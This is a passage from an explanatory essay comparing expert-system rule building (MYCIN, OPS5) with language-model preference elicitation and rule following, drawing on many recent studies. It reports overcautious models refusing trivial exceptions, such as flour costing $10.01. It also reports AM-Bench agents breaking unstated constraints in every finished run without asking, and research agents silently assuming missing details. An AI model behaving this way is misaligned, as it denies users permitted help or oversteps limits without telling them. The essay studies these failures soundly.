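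It is also unclear whose preferences the 30 participants were describing. Hyk and Saisubramanian used a "fixed preference profile" across the three methods so that a change of mind between sessions would not affect the comparison. They do not say whether each participant supplied a profile or received one. Every scenario has a single correct answer, which suggests that everyone worked from the same assigned profile. But participants also rated whether the rules matched their "true preferences", which would be an odd thing to ask if the preferences had been assigned to them.

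If the profiles were assigned, the study shows that people can convey preferences they have just read, but not whether they know their own. Even if the profiles described participants' own preferences, the study could not detect mistakes in those descriptions, because it treated them as correct. A better test would ask each participant to choose an action in all 55 scenarios, preferably some weeks later, and score the rules against those choices. GATE's experiments came closer, because participants judged the test cases themselves.

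CLIPR also assumes that a user's preferences stay stable while it is in use. Its revisions are meant to correct errors from the interview, not to track changes in those preferences.

### Does ordinary language prevent translation errors?

*BC Protocol* argues that translating an expert's knowledge into if-then rules, as knowledge engineers used to do, is unnecessary when the product is ordinary language. Its method still uses a human knowledge engineer, who questions an expert aloud. The edited conversation becomes training data for a language model.

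The two researchers tested this on themselves. One was the expert and the other the engineer, and they discussed creative decisions in fiction. They produced 20 explanations in conversation, and the expert wrote another 20 alone. Three language models rated both sets from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Conversation | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Naturalness of the reasoning** | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| **Completeness of the reasoning** | 2.91 | 2.63 |
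| **Unstated assumptions made explicit** | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| **Exploration of "what if" alternatives** | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| **Information density** | 3.02 | 4.07 |

Only the differences in naturalness and information density were statistically significant. A high score for naturalness required hesitation, trial and error and self-correction, which are common in conversation but usually removed by writers. The conversations did no better at drawing out unstated assumptions, which is more important because that is the main reason to have an interviewer. With 20 samples per group and one expert, this is weak evidence either way.

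The claim about translation is partly right, because nobody has to decide in advance which terms an expert may use. But in the BC Protocol somebody still cuts the transcript into separate judgements, discards incomplete ones and removes most of the questions, and any of these steps can change the meaning.

Preference rules can lose meaning in the same way. Hyk and Saisubramanian print part of a conversation from their study next to the rules that CLIPR wrote from it:

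- The model asked about drinks with a meal and the user wanted them cold. The rule covers all drinks.
- The user wanted no caffeine after 2 pm. The rule bans it after lunch.
- The user was on a diet but liked sweet things, and so preferred fruit to chips. The rule prefers healthier snacks and doesn't mention sweetness.

Other parts of the conversation may have justified some of these changes, but they resemble what happened to RULE200, whose author typed "you think" and got a rule that stated a fact. MYCIN dropped the phrase because its format could not express it, whereas the language model left out "with a meal" even though it could have written it.

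Keeping the whole transcript, as GATE does, avoids this loss but leaves the executor to interpret it. Li and colleagues describe a person who said that an email address didn't need a period after the @ sign. GPT-4o then predicted that this person would reject "user@domain.edu", which has one, but the person accepted it. GPT-4 predicted this answer correctly. The person's two answers are compatible, since someone can accept a period without requiring one, but Li and colleagues treat the first as noise.

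### What the interviewer assumes

Language models have largely solved the problem of slow interviews. They are also trained on text about almost every subject, so Ruth would not have to explain what a booking is. But this familiarity may make them worse interviewers. *BC Protocol* argues that an interviewer who knows nearly as much as the expert asks too few questions, because both take the same things for granted. The best interviewer can follow the conversation but still needs the important decisions explained. If Ruth says she always explains a refusal, a language model trained on many polite refusals may assume she means the usual sort of explanation and never ask whether she would name the club that has taken the hall.

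There is some evidence that models steer interviews. Li and colleagues tried Mixtral, an open model from that period, as the interviewer for the articles task. One user mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral asked about almost nothing else. When the user asked more than ten turns later to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about running as preparation for a post-apocalyptic emergency. Overall, Mixtral performed about as well as GPT-4, so this would not have shown up in average accuracy. Newer models are probably better at changing the subject, but Li and colleagues had also seen GPT-4 lose track of the task in free conversation, so they restricted it to one type of question at a time.

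An interviewer's plan can also be too rigid. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask about films, moving from general questions to specific ones. They took written user profiles with headings such as genre, theme and director, sorted the entries from general to specific, and had a language model write a question for each. They then removed the entries one at a time, starting with the most specific, and trained a smaller model to ask the question that would restore the next missing entry. A model trained this way learns how earlier profiles were organised, much as ROGET used the organisation of earlier rule bases. It will probably ask good questions about directors but may never find out that someone only watches films short enough to finish before bed. The tests could not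 reveal this weakness because the simulated user answered from a profile of the same kind.

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, show that a poorly aimed interview can do little to help a model predict a person's choices. They had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked one question in each of ten psychological areas, then three to five follow-ups that built on the person's own words. The participants also answered 25 dilemmas in which values conflicted. GPT-5 predicted 40.0 percent of their answers correctly with the full transcript and 39.2 percent with no information about the person. Always guessing the most common answer among the other participants was correct 40.7 percent of the time.

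Tailored follow-up questions did not lead to reliably better predictions than standard ones, although follow-ups should give a language model an advantage over a questionnaire. Among the 26 people who answered both kinds, predictions were 40.2 percent correct with the tailored questions and 39.4 percent with the four standard ones. For 85 percent of the wrong predictions, another model found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's real choice over the alternatives.

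The interviews did raise the share of people whose Myers-Briggs personality type GPT-5 could name in two guesses, from 33 to 54 percent. The interviewer had asked about psychological traits and learned about those, which is close to Forsythe's complaint about the engineers. Su and colleagues' result does not contradict the better results for GATE and CLIPR, because those interviewers asked about the kind of decision they would later have to predict. A model writing Ruth's rules should therefore ask about refusals and spend little time on her personality.

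CLIPR gets this focus from its example requests, which Hyk and Saisubramanian assume already cover the relevant preferences. If Ruth's examples include no complaints, nothing in them prompts the model to ask how she answers one. So whoever chooses the examples still has to do part of the conceptual work that ROGET was supposed to do.

### Can the questions change the answers?

An interviewer may also lead people towards particular answers, but there is little direct evidence that language models do this. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), one participant complained that some survey statements revised by a language model were "a little leading".

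Li and colleagues looked for an effect of the interview on people's preferences and found none. For each test case, about the same proportion said yes after a GATE interview as after writing a description. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 shifted everyone's preferences in the same direction, but it could still have shifted some people's one way and some the other, leaving the averages unchanged. The people who wrote descriptions had also just spent several minutes putting their preferences into words. If explaining a preference changes it, as it did for the students who chose posters, both groups' preferences would have changed. It would be more informative to compare them with people who judged the cases before being asked about their preferences.

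### Do people approve rules too easily?

A user who reviews the finished list could catch many of these errors. Hyk and Saisubramanian report that 93.8 percent of participants agreed that CLIPR's rules accurately represented their true preferences, and they offer this as evidence that the rules were faithful. (93.8 percent of 30 people isn't a whole number, so the figure may be based on a different number of responses.) The agreement could also mean that people approve any reasonable list after a pleasant conversation, which was Bloomfield's worry about experts and induced rules.

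*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Its 180 participants made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. An assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before recommending something, and answered the other half immediately. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke one of the requirements. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that the person could install without help but that would arrive in two weeks, when the deadline was one week.

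| | After questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged** | 52% | 39% |
| **Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged** | 76% | 61% |
| **Average time spent reading it** | 55 seconds | 81 seconds |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They were also more likely to miss an error in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about than an error elsewhere. When the error was in a part it had asked about, they accepted 60 percent of recommendations and described the error in 23 percent of cases. When the error was elsewhere, they accepted 43 percent and described the error in 37 percent.

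Some of this is reasonable, because the recommendations fit people's preferences better after the questions and there was less to change. Without questions, and in the parts it hadn't asked about, the assistant picked options at random, so people had more reason to object. But better-fitting recommendations do not easily explain why people reported fewer errors in precisely the parts they had just discussed.

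Zheng and colleagues tested recommendations, not rules. A short list of rules may be easier to check than a 200-word plan, but it may also be harder, because Ruth can compare a delivery date with a deadline but has nothing similar to compare a rule with. If the effect carries over, she would check the rule about refusals least carefully, because the model asked her about refusals. Planting a wrong rule in people's lists and counting how many approve it would settle the question with fairly little effort.

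In the meantime, the assistant could show Ruth what a rule does. She would probably agree with "Always explain a refusal" when she read it. But if she saw a draft refusal that told the judo club which other group has the hall on Saturday, she might notice that she never meant the rule to require that.

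## Do the rules still fail on cases nobody foresaw?

Ruth can correct the rule about refusals once she sees a draft that gives away too much, but she can't do that for a kind of email that has never come up. Expert systems were notorious for failing on cases nobody had foreseen, a weakness engineers called brittleness. Many gave good advice on the cases their builders had in mind but went badly wrong on cases just outside them.

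### Rules without reasons

Clancey found one source of the problem while trying to turn MYCIN into a teaching program called GUIDON. His main example in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) is RULE543, which applies when a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence about the cause is only circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. The rule then gives some support to three kinds of bacteria, most strongly to *E. coli* (0.4).

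The rule makes sense because steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. But MYCIN did not contain that reason, so its WHY command could only show the rule, which was little help to a medical student.

The missing reason also matters for unusual patients. Clancey points out that experts can break a rule in a difficult case because they can think about why it holds. A physician who knows why steroids matter might suspect the same bacteria in someone whose immune system was weak for another reason, or might give the rule less weight after a single dose, but RULE543 alone doesn't support either step.

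MYCIN could even skip an important question by inferring the answer. In one consultation, it asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences, and the physician answered no. One rule then concluded that the patient was not immunosuppressed, and a second rule concluded from this that the patient had not received steroids, both with certainty. If a physician had given the same answer about a patient on a short course of steroids, MYCIN would not have taken the steroids into account, and nothing would have shown the omission.

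Bobrow and colleagues describe this as typical of practical expert systems, whose rules suited a single task and often did not specify the limits of their knowledge. Researchers did build deeper programs, such as SOPHIE, which found the broken part in a device by reasoning from first principles about how the device works. But such programs were usually too slow for large practical problems, so shallow rules were a reasonable choice at the time.

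### Why testing missed the gaps

In the standard joke about brittleness, a program diagnoses a man as pregnant because his laboratory results fit and nobody has told it that men don't become pregnant. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* (Compton, Preston and colleagues, 1996) retells the story, which it says may be apocryphal. The paper notes that an expert system may outperform a trainee but lacks the trainee's sense that a case might be beyond their ability.

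Checking that the rules cover every possible case helps little in practice because there are too many cases. One of the medical datasets that Compton and colleagues used had 32 attributes per patient. Even if each attribute had only two values, there would be more than four billion combinations, most of which would never occur. Experts also tend to speculate about combinations they have never seen, so filling every gap would produce many rules that nobody had good reason to trust. A high test score before release meant that errors would be rare, but it did not show what they would be or how much harm they would do.

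Compton and colleagues therefore tried to make the program recognise unfamiliar cases. For each sequence of rules, it recorded the values from earlier cases and warned when a new case had a value outside that record. This would catch the pregnant man if every earlier patient with that diagnosis had been a woman. In an initial trial with 600 rebuilt rules from a medical system, the program warned about every error it made, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40 percent of cases. In larger tests with simulated experts, the warnings caught many errors but not all of them. The method checks one attribute at a time, so it can miss an unusual combination of familiar values.

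Another approach was to supply the missing common sense. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge by hand, so that expert systems could use it when their own rules didn't cover a case. Decades of work produced millions of statements. Some companies and government agencies used Cyc, but it never became a standard foundation for expert systems.

### A letter of condolence

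Language models already have much of the general knowledge that Cyc's staff tried to write down, but they may not use it when it conflicts with a stored rule.

Suppose the man who ran the judo club for 20 years dies, and Ruth asks her assistant to write to his widow. Her first rule, drawn from her edits to booking emails, is to keep replies under 100 words. A program like MYCIN would need a condition specifying whether a condolence letter counts as a reply. If the letter counted, the program would enforce the limit; otherwise the rule would have no effect. A language model can instead interpret what the rule means. It may infer that Ruth wasn't thinking of bereavement when she shortened those emails, and use its general knowledge of condolence letters to write 200 words. It can also check the length with her.

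The right length depends on why Ruth cut the booking emails. The limit should not apply here if she thinks people asking about a Saturday want a quick answer, but it probably should if she dislikes effusive writing. Her list doesn't record the reason, just as MYCIN didn't record the reason for RULE543. The model can at least guess the reason, but Ruth sees only the finished letter. If it is tactful and 90 words long, she may not realise that a rule about bookings made it short.

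She probably never thought to add "except when somebody has died". *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues that people can't list in advance everything that might matter to them and often leave out what seems obvious.

### Filling gaps from general knowledge

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They included half of a task's requirements in each prompt and checked whether the output also met the other half.

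In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The figure was 70.7 percent for requirements about format, but only 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as an exception for condolence letters. The models included GPT-4o and o3-mini. Current models probably meet more unstated requirements, but they may still handle exceptions less reliably than general good practice.

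CLIPR's high score on new kinds of case does not settle the matter, because most of those answers were easy to guess.

### Preferences in the wrong place

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested a problem close to Ruth's. The researchers gave ten models the stored profiles of ten invented users. Each profile held about 150 facts and preferences, including five preferences about style, such as a humorous tone or bold formatting. The models then wrote formal messages for 39 situations, such as applying for a bank loan or resolving a tax discrepancy. Three annotators had decided which preferences suited each situation, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

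Models wrongly applied unsuitable preferences between 38 and 86 percent of the time. One loan application opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" The models had not forgotten anything, since all ten could list the stored preferences perfectly. The researchers also tried an instruction to use suitable preferences and suppress unsuitable ones:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the instruction |
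|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

The instruction made a large difference and had little downside. It seems these models could often detect when a preference did not fit, but by default tended to use it because it was in the profile.

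Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, found the same bias when models only had to classify a preference. Given one preference and one request, the model decided whether the preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. When the right choice was to ignore it, people were correct 86 percent of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38 percent and GPT-5 12 percent. When models wrote full answers, they rarely overlooked a relevant preference. *OP-Bench* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Models gave more attention (the weight a model puts on each piece of its input) to stored memories than to the user's question, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

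Feng and colleagues also tested a remedy, which treats the wording of a request as evidence about what the user wants:

$$P(i \mid m, q) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\,P(i \mid m).$$

Here $i$ is a possible intention, $m$ is the stored preferences and $q$ is the request. The first term on the right is the probability that a user with that intention would have phrased the request this way. For example, someone who likes music with a strong beat and wants it now is unlikely to ask for something to fall asleep to. The method improved accuracy by about 35 percent and fixed nearly 80 percent of the bad answers in a sample from a commercial assistant, though the 80 percent doesn't account for any good answers it may have made worse. It would help Ruth less, because "write to his widow" gives little evidence of how long the letter should be.

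### The same preference in two situations

The most recent of these tests is also the hardest. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, wrote 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user's preference and request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. Eight models first chose from four prepared replies and then wrote their own. The table gives results for four of the eight:

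| Model | Chose correctly in both situations | Wrote a suitable answer in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| **Grok 4.6** | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

One user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee but has just enough credit at a market stall for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the prepared reply that recommended the urn coffee, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip that coffee and go to another shop later.

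The written scores probably make the models look worse than they are. A user who drinks only one kind of coffee might really prefer to wait. Lu and colleagues also counted an answer as a failure if it relied on the preference, even implicitly, in the wrong situation. They excluded pairs in which an answer offered two options without choosing, though offering Ruth both a short letter and a longer one might be the most helpful response. Still, 71 to 92 percent is a strong tendency to use the preference regardless of the situation.

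A stricter prompt helped less here than in *BenchPreS*, raising GPT-6 Astra's rate of suitable pairs from 17.9 to 26.8 percent. Most people can see that a court clerk should not receive jokes, but in these situations the model has to work out that a preference no longer fits. The condolence letter is more like these situations than like the court clerk example.

### When a rule should bend

A rule can also cover a case clearly and still give a bad result. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared 303 people with 13 models in ten scenarios. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to spend more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the people asked, 92.3 percent would buy it, while the models usually refused.

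People also considered how large the exception was. When asked about an address outside a delivery area, 90.6 percent refused if it was 15 miles outside, but 59.6 percent accepted if it was 0.01 miles outside. Most models refused almost regardless of distance. The test required a yes or no, which ruled out the sensible step of messaging the friend. It also used models that are no longer current, such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.

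Further training on human answers made the models more flexible. Before this training, GPT-4o's refusal rates differed from people's by 42.6 percentage points on average. Training on yes-or-no answers reduced the gap to 29.3 points, and training on only 50 answers with explanations reduced it to 15.9. This fits Clancey's view that knowing why a rule holds helps people decide when to break it. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better after training on plain answers than on explanations, so explanations may not always be necessary.

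### Noticing and asking

A model that can't tell whether a rule applies can ask, which is its clearest advantage over a program that only matches conditions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) studied how often models do this by giving ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked only to answer, even the models most likely to seek clarification did so on only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions.

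Supplying relevant documents made the models even less likely to ask. A list of preference rules might have a similar effect if it makes a request look more complete than it is, but the experiment did not test this.

Newer systems that carry out longer tasks behave the same way. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as the period or place from questions for three research agents, which search for documents and write reports. The agents mostly did not acknowledge that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and continued. The reports met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as often as when the questions were complete. Checking the citations would therefore not show a reader that the report might answer a different question.

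### A guess that looks like an answer

Expert systems did not always fail visibly either. MYCIN would have ignored the steroids without any warning, which is the kind of failure Compton and colleagues complained about. But some mistakes were obvious, such as describing a man as pregnant, and an engineer who found one could trace it to particular rules. PLANT/ds occasionally gave no answer at all. A language model's mistakes can be harder to notice because a bad guess can read as well as a good one.

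Whether a failure shows depends partly on what the user left out. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, ran 48 computer tasks with 20 combinations of a model and the software that connects it to its tools. Sometimes they gave full instructions, and sometimes they removed the goal or a constraint, such as a ban on opening certain files:

| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints |
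|---|---|---|
| **Complete** | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| **Goal missing** | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| **Constraint missing** | 77.5% | 4.7% |

When a goal was left out of the instructions, the agents usually left the work unfinished, which a user would notice. When a constraint was left out, they finished as often as ever, but every finished run broke that constraint. The agents could not have known some of the constraints, but they seldom asked. Huang and colleagues estimate that even if every agent that asked a question had received the full instructions, only 3.2 percent of these runs would have finished the task within the constraints.

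For Ruth, the new approach is probably still better than the old one. MYCIN's methods could not have produced any letter to the widow, and she can read the assistant's draft before it goes out. The advantage is smaller if the assistant sends emails without showing her, because she would discover each bad guess only from other people's reactions.

Compton and colleagues' warnings might work better now, because a language model could compare emails by meaning instead of one attribute at a time. The assistant could record the kinds of email to which it has applied each rule, and tell Ruth that it has never used the 100-word limit in an email about a bereavement. The assistant might still give many unnecessary warnings, and Ruth would start to ignore them if two in five emails produced one.

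She could also add the reason to the rule: "Keep replies under 100 words, because people asking about bookings want a quick answer." Even if that was not her original reason, she could adopt it, and the assistant could use it to decide whether the limit applies to an email that is not about a booking.

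## Who decides when the rules conflict or are vague?

A reason can help the assistant decide whether a rule applies, but sometimes two rules clearly apply and it can't follow both. One of Ruth's rules keeps replies under 100 words, and another requires an explanation for every refusal. Suppose a proper explanation of why the judo club can't have its Saturday takes 130 words. Ruth's list doesn't rank the two rules, so the assistant has to choose between them.

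The designers of expert systems had to decide in advance what to do when rules conflicted or were vague, because an inference engine could only follow a fixed procedure for combining rules.

### Adding up the evidence in MYCIN

Nearly all of MYCIN's rules carried a number called a certainty factor, such as the 0.9 in RULE200. Certainty factors ran from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties $X$ and $Y$, the program combined them as

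$$X + Y(1 - X).$$

Certainties of 0.4 and 0.3 therefore gave 0.58, and each further rule closed part of the remaining gap to 1.

Evidence on opposite sides caused more trouble. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, explains that MYCIN originally totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and then subtracted. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total in favour to 0.999. A single opposing rule of 0.8 then reduced the result to 0.199, and MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown. In about 1977 the group changed the formula for opposing evidence to

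$$\frac{X + Y}{1 - \min(|X|, |Y|)},$$

which gives more than 0.99 in the same case. The medical rules had not changed, but the program went from knowing nothing to near certainty.

The numbers also mixed the probability of an infection with the danger of missing it. A rule about burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, partly because those infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics. A reader could not tell how much of the rule's certainty came from each factor.

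MYCIN worked well with rough numbers. In 1979 Clancey and a colleague, Greg Cooper, rounded all the certainties to coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. With steps of 0.2, the recommended treatment never changed. With only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, it changed in three cases. Many conclusions depended on a single rule, so there were often no certainties to combine, and one drug often worked against several of the suspected bacteria.

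Certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*. Heckerman and Shortliffe later described the limitations of certainty factors in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* and argued that belief networks overcome many of them. A belief network uses probabilities and records which facts depend on which others.

### Rules that depended on each other

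*Knowledge Engineering* admits that MYCIN's experts sometimes had to look at the other rules, or know how the program would use a new one, before they could write it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints emails from 1976 that show how this affected the people writing the rules.

Victor Yu, who was developing the meningitis rules, gave some of them certainties as low as 0.05. Each of these rules was too weak to matter alone, and Yu relied on the formula to add them up sensibly. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the system worse. Yu replied that this would be easier than adding to the older rules on blood infections, because the meningitis rules had clear guidelines for assigning certainties. Yu thought an outsider's addition to the older rules would probably make the system malfunction.

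Clancey found a more basic problem and illustrated it with three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

- If the forecast gives a 20 percent chance of rain, expect rain (0.1).
- If it is summer, expect rain (−0.9).
- If there are many clouds, expect rain (0.1).

When all three conditions hold, the original formula gives −0.71, which is strong evidence against rain. Clancey's estimate was 0.5, because clouds and a forecast of possible rain are much stronger signs of rain in summer, when both are unusual. The revised formula is even further off, at about −0.88.

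Each rule may look reasonable by itself, but the formula fails because it assumes that the weight of each piece of evidence doesn't depend on what else is true. Clancey's remedy was to write separate rules for combinations of evidence, but an expert can do that only after seeing the other rules.

### Choosing one rule in OPS5

OPS5, a programming language for rule-based systems, chose between rules instead of adding up their conclusions. On each cycle, it found every rule whose conditions matched the current facts, picked one, and carried out that rule's actions. Programmers called picking the rule "conflict resolution", although the matching rules did not have to contradict each other.

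In one of its two standard strategies, OPS5 picked a rule as follows:

1. Discard any match that has already been used.
2. Prefer rules that match the most recent facts.
3. If there is a tie, prefer the rule that makes the most tests.
4. If there is still a tie, choose arbitrarily.

Step 3 favours the more specific rule, since a rule that applies less often is more likely to suit the cases it covers. If both of Ruth's rules matched equally recent facts, OPS5 would pick "Always explain a refusal", because that rule applies only to refusals, while the word limit applies to every reply.

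In *Portable Inference Engine*, Le and Homeier criticised this approach in CLIPS, a similar system from NASA. They argued that one built-in strategy could not suit every application. Programmers who wanted different priorities had to build them into the rules, which made the rules harder to understand. Their own design let programmers write a separate strategy for each group of rules.

MYCIN and OPS5 could both combine rules badly, but an engineer could look up the procedure and work out why one rule had prevailed.

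### The same rules with different executors

When a language model applies the rules, nobody writes that procedure down. Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters by keeping the rules fixed and changing the executor. They used choices between AI answers from AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), with 520 to 800 choices per dataset for writing rules and 128 to 400 for testing them. They ran the experiment with six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-5.4-nano, on all three datasets. The results below are averages over the 18 combinations of model and dataset.

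The simplest executors get a language model's verdict on each rule separately. A majority vote counts the verdicts, while a priority vote follows the applicable rule that was most accurate on earlier choices. The two methods can easily disagree. Suppose Ruth's assistant has two drafts for the judo club. Draft A has 90 words and no explanation. Draft B has 130 words, explains the refusal and ends with an exclamation mark.

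| Rule | Favours | Accuracy on Ruth's past choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep replies under 100 words** | A | 70% |
| **Never use exclamation marks** | A | 70% |
| **Always explain a refusal** | B | 80% |

A majority vote picks A, by two rules to one. A priority vote picks B, because the third rule is the most accurate.

Accuracy alone doesn't settle which is better. If the rules made their errors independently and neither draft was more likely beforehand, the odds that Ruth prefers A would be

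$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 1.36,$$

so A would be the better guess. If the first two rules were only 65 percent accurate, the odds would fall to 0.86 and B would be better. B would also be better if those two rules always gave the same verdict, perhaps because short drafts rarely contain exclamation marks, since the calculation would then be counting the same evidence twice. This is close to Clancey's problem with the umbrella. The right answer depends on how the rules are related, which Ruth's list doesn't record.

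Clifford and colleagues ran every executor on rules from *Inverse Constitutional AI* and on rules from their refined procedure, ICAI+. ICAI+ tests each candidate rule on a sample of choices and discards those that rarely apply or do little better than guessing. If a rule is only moderately accurate, a language model rewrites it after seeing examples where it worked and where it failed.

| Executor | Accuracy, original rules | Accuracy, refined rules | Agreement with language model, original rules | Agreement with language model, refined rules |
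|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language model** | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| **Majority vote** | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| **Priority vote** | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| **Many small decision trees** | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| **One decision tree** | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

The difference in accuracy between two executors understates how often they disagree. There are only two options, so when they disagree, exactly one is right. With the original rules, the language model and the majority vote disagreed on 26.6 percent of choices, and their accuracy differed by 3.8 points. The disagreements in which the language model was right must therefore have made up about 15.2 percent of all choices, and those in which the majority vote was right about 11.4 percent. With the refined rules, their accuracy differed by less than a point, but they still disagreed on more than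 a fifth of choices. Two assistants could therefore use the same list of rules, suit Ruth about equally well on average, and still often send different emails.

Refining the rules seems to have reduced the disagreement, though both agreement figures are uncertain by about four points either way. One original rule favoured the answer with "more specific and professional language", which leaves a lot to interpretation. A refined rule favoured concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity". That exception settles one conflict inside the rule, so the executor doesn't have to. Le and Homeier considered settling conflicts inside rules a fault in CLIPS, but it may suit Ruth, who can read an exception more easily than a program's strategy.

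Clifford and colleagues point out that the language model can fill gaps in the rules with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy comes from the model and not from the list. Its higher accuracy on the original rules therefore doesn't show that it understood them better. This fits the earlier finding from *Inverse Constitutional AI* that a model did almost as well on AlpacaEval without any rules. The researchers had selected rules that worked well together under a majority vote, but the vote's accuracy fell from 69.5 percent on the choices used for that selection to 60.7 percent on new ones.

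A decision tree, which checks one rule at a time and branches on the verdict, might seem a good compromise because people can read it. But it represents a majority vote very inefficiently. To conclude that A has won among $d$ rules, where $d$ is odd, a branch must have found at least $(d+1)/2$ verdicts for A. Each branch therefore covers few of the possible patterns of verdicts, and Clifford and colleagues prove that the tree needs at least

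$$2^{(d-1)/2}$$

endpoints. With 29 rules, that is 16,384. A priority vote needs only $2d+1$, or 59. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to follow a few important rules and ignore the combined weight of the rest.

### The same rule with different models

So far the verdict on each rule has been fixed, but models can also disagree about which answer a rule favours. Clifford and colleagues took ten rules written by each of the six models and had all six models apply them to the same pairs of answers. When two models agreed that one of the original rules applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Agreement was only slightly higher for the refined rules, at 73.0 percent.

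A single model was not very consistent either. When Clifford and colleagues ran the same model repeatedly on the same rules, its verdicts matched 80.5 percent of the time. So most of the disagreement between models would probably occur even if Ruth never changed models, and switching adds about eight percentage points. One small model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowered the average agreement between models. The ten pairs without it agreed about 75 percent of the time on the original rules.

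Expert systems used vague words. For example, MYCIN asked whether the dose of an earlier drug had been "adequate", and its design relied on the physician understanding the word as the expert who wrote the rules did. Experts could add a clarification, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concedes that ambiguity could remain. Once the physician answered, though, MYCIN applied the rule the same way every time.

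Whether "Always explain a refusal" conflicts with the 100-word limit depends on what counts as an explanation. If "the hall is already booked" is enough, the assistant can easily stay under the limit. If Ruth expects an account of how she allocates Saturdays, it can't. Two models could rank her rules identically and still write different replies because they interpret "explain" differently.

### Why CLIPR's rules transferred better

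Hyk and Saisubramanian found that CLIPR's rules often worked when a different model applied them. But they checked whether the second model made the right final choice, whereas Clifford and colleagues compared verdicts on individual rules. Two models can disagree about one rule and still choose the same drink, because another rule determines the choice or only one drink is suitable.

CLIPR's job was also easier because the tasks were narrow and the possible actions were fixed. "Always serve drinks cold" leaves little to interpret when the options are iced tea, water and coffee. Each benchmark also had one invented user with consistent preferences, while Clifford and colleagues' rules had to summarise many people's choices about answers on almost any subject. "Never use exclamation marks" would probably transfer as well as CLIPR's rules did, but "Always explain a refusal" might not.

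Neither study shows how much each of these differences matters. Hyk and Saisubramanian suggest that the same rules could guide open-ended tasks, but they tested only choices from a fixed set, partly to score accuracy exactly. A useful test would give CLIPR's rules to several models and have them write full replies.

### Tests with conflicting principles

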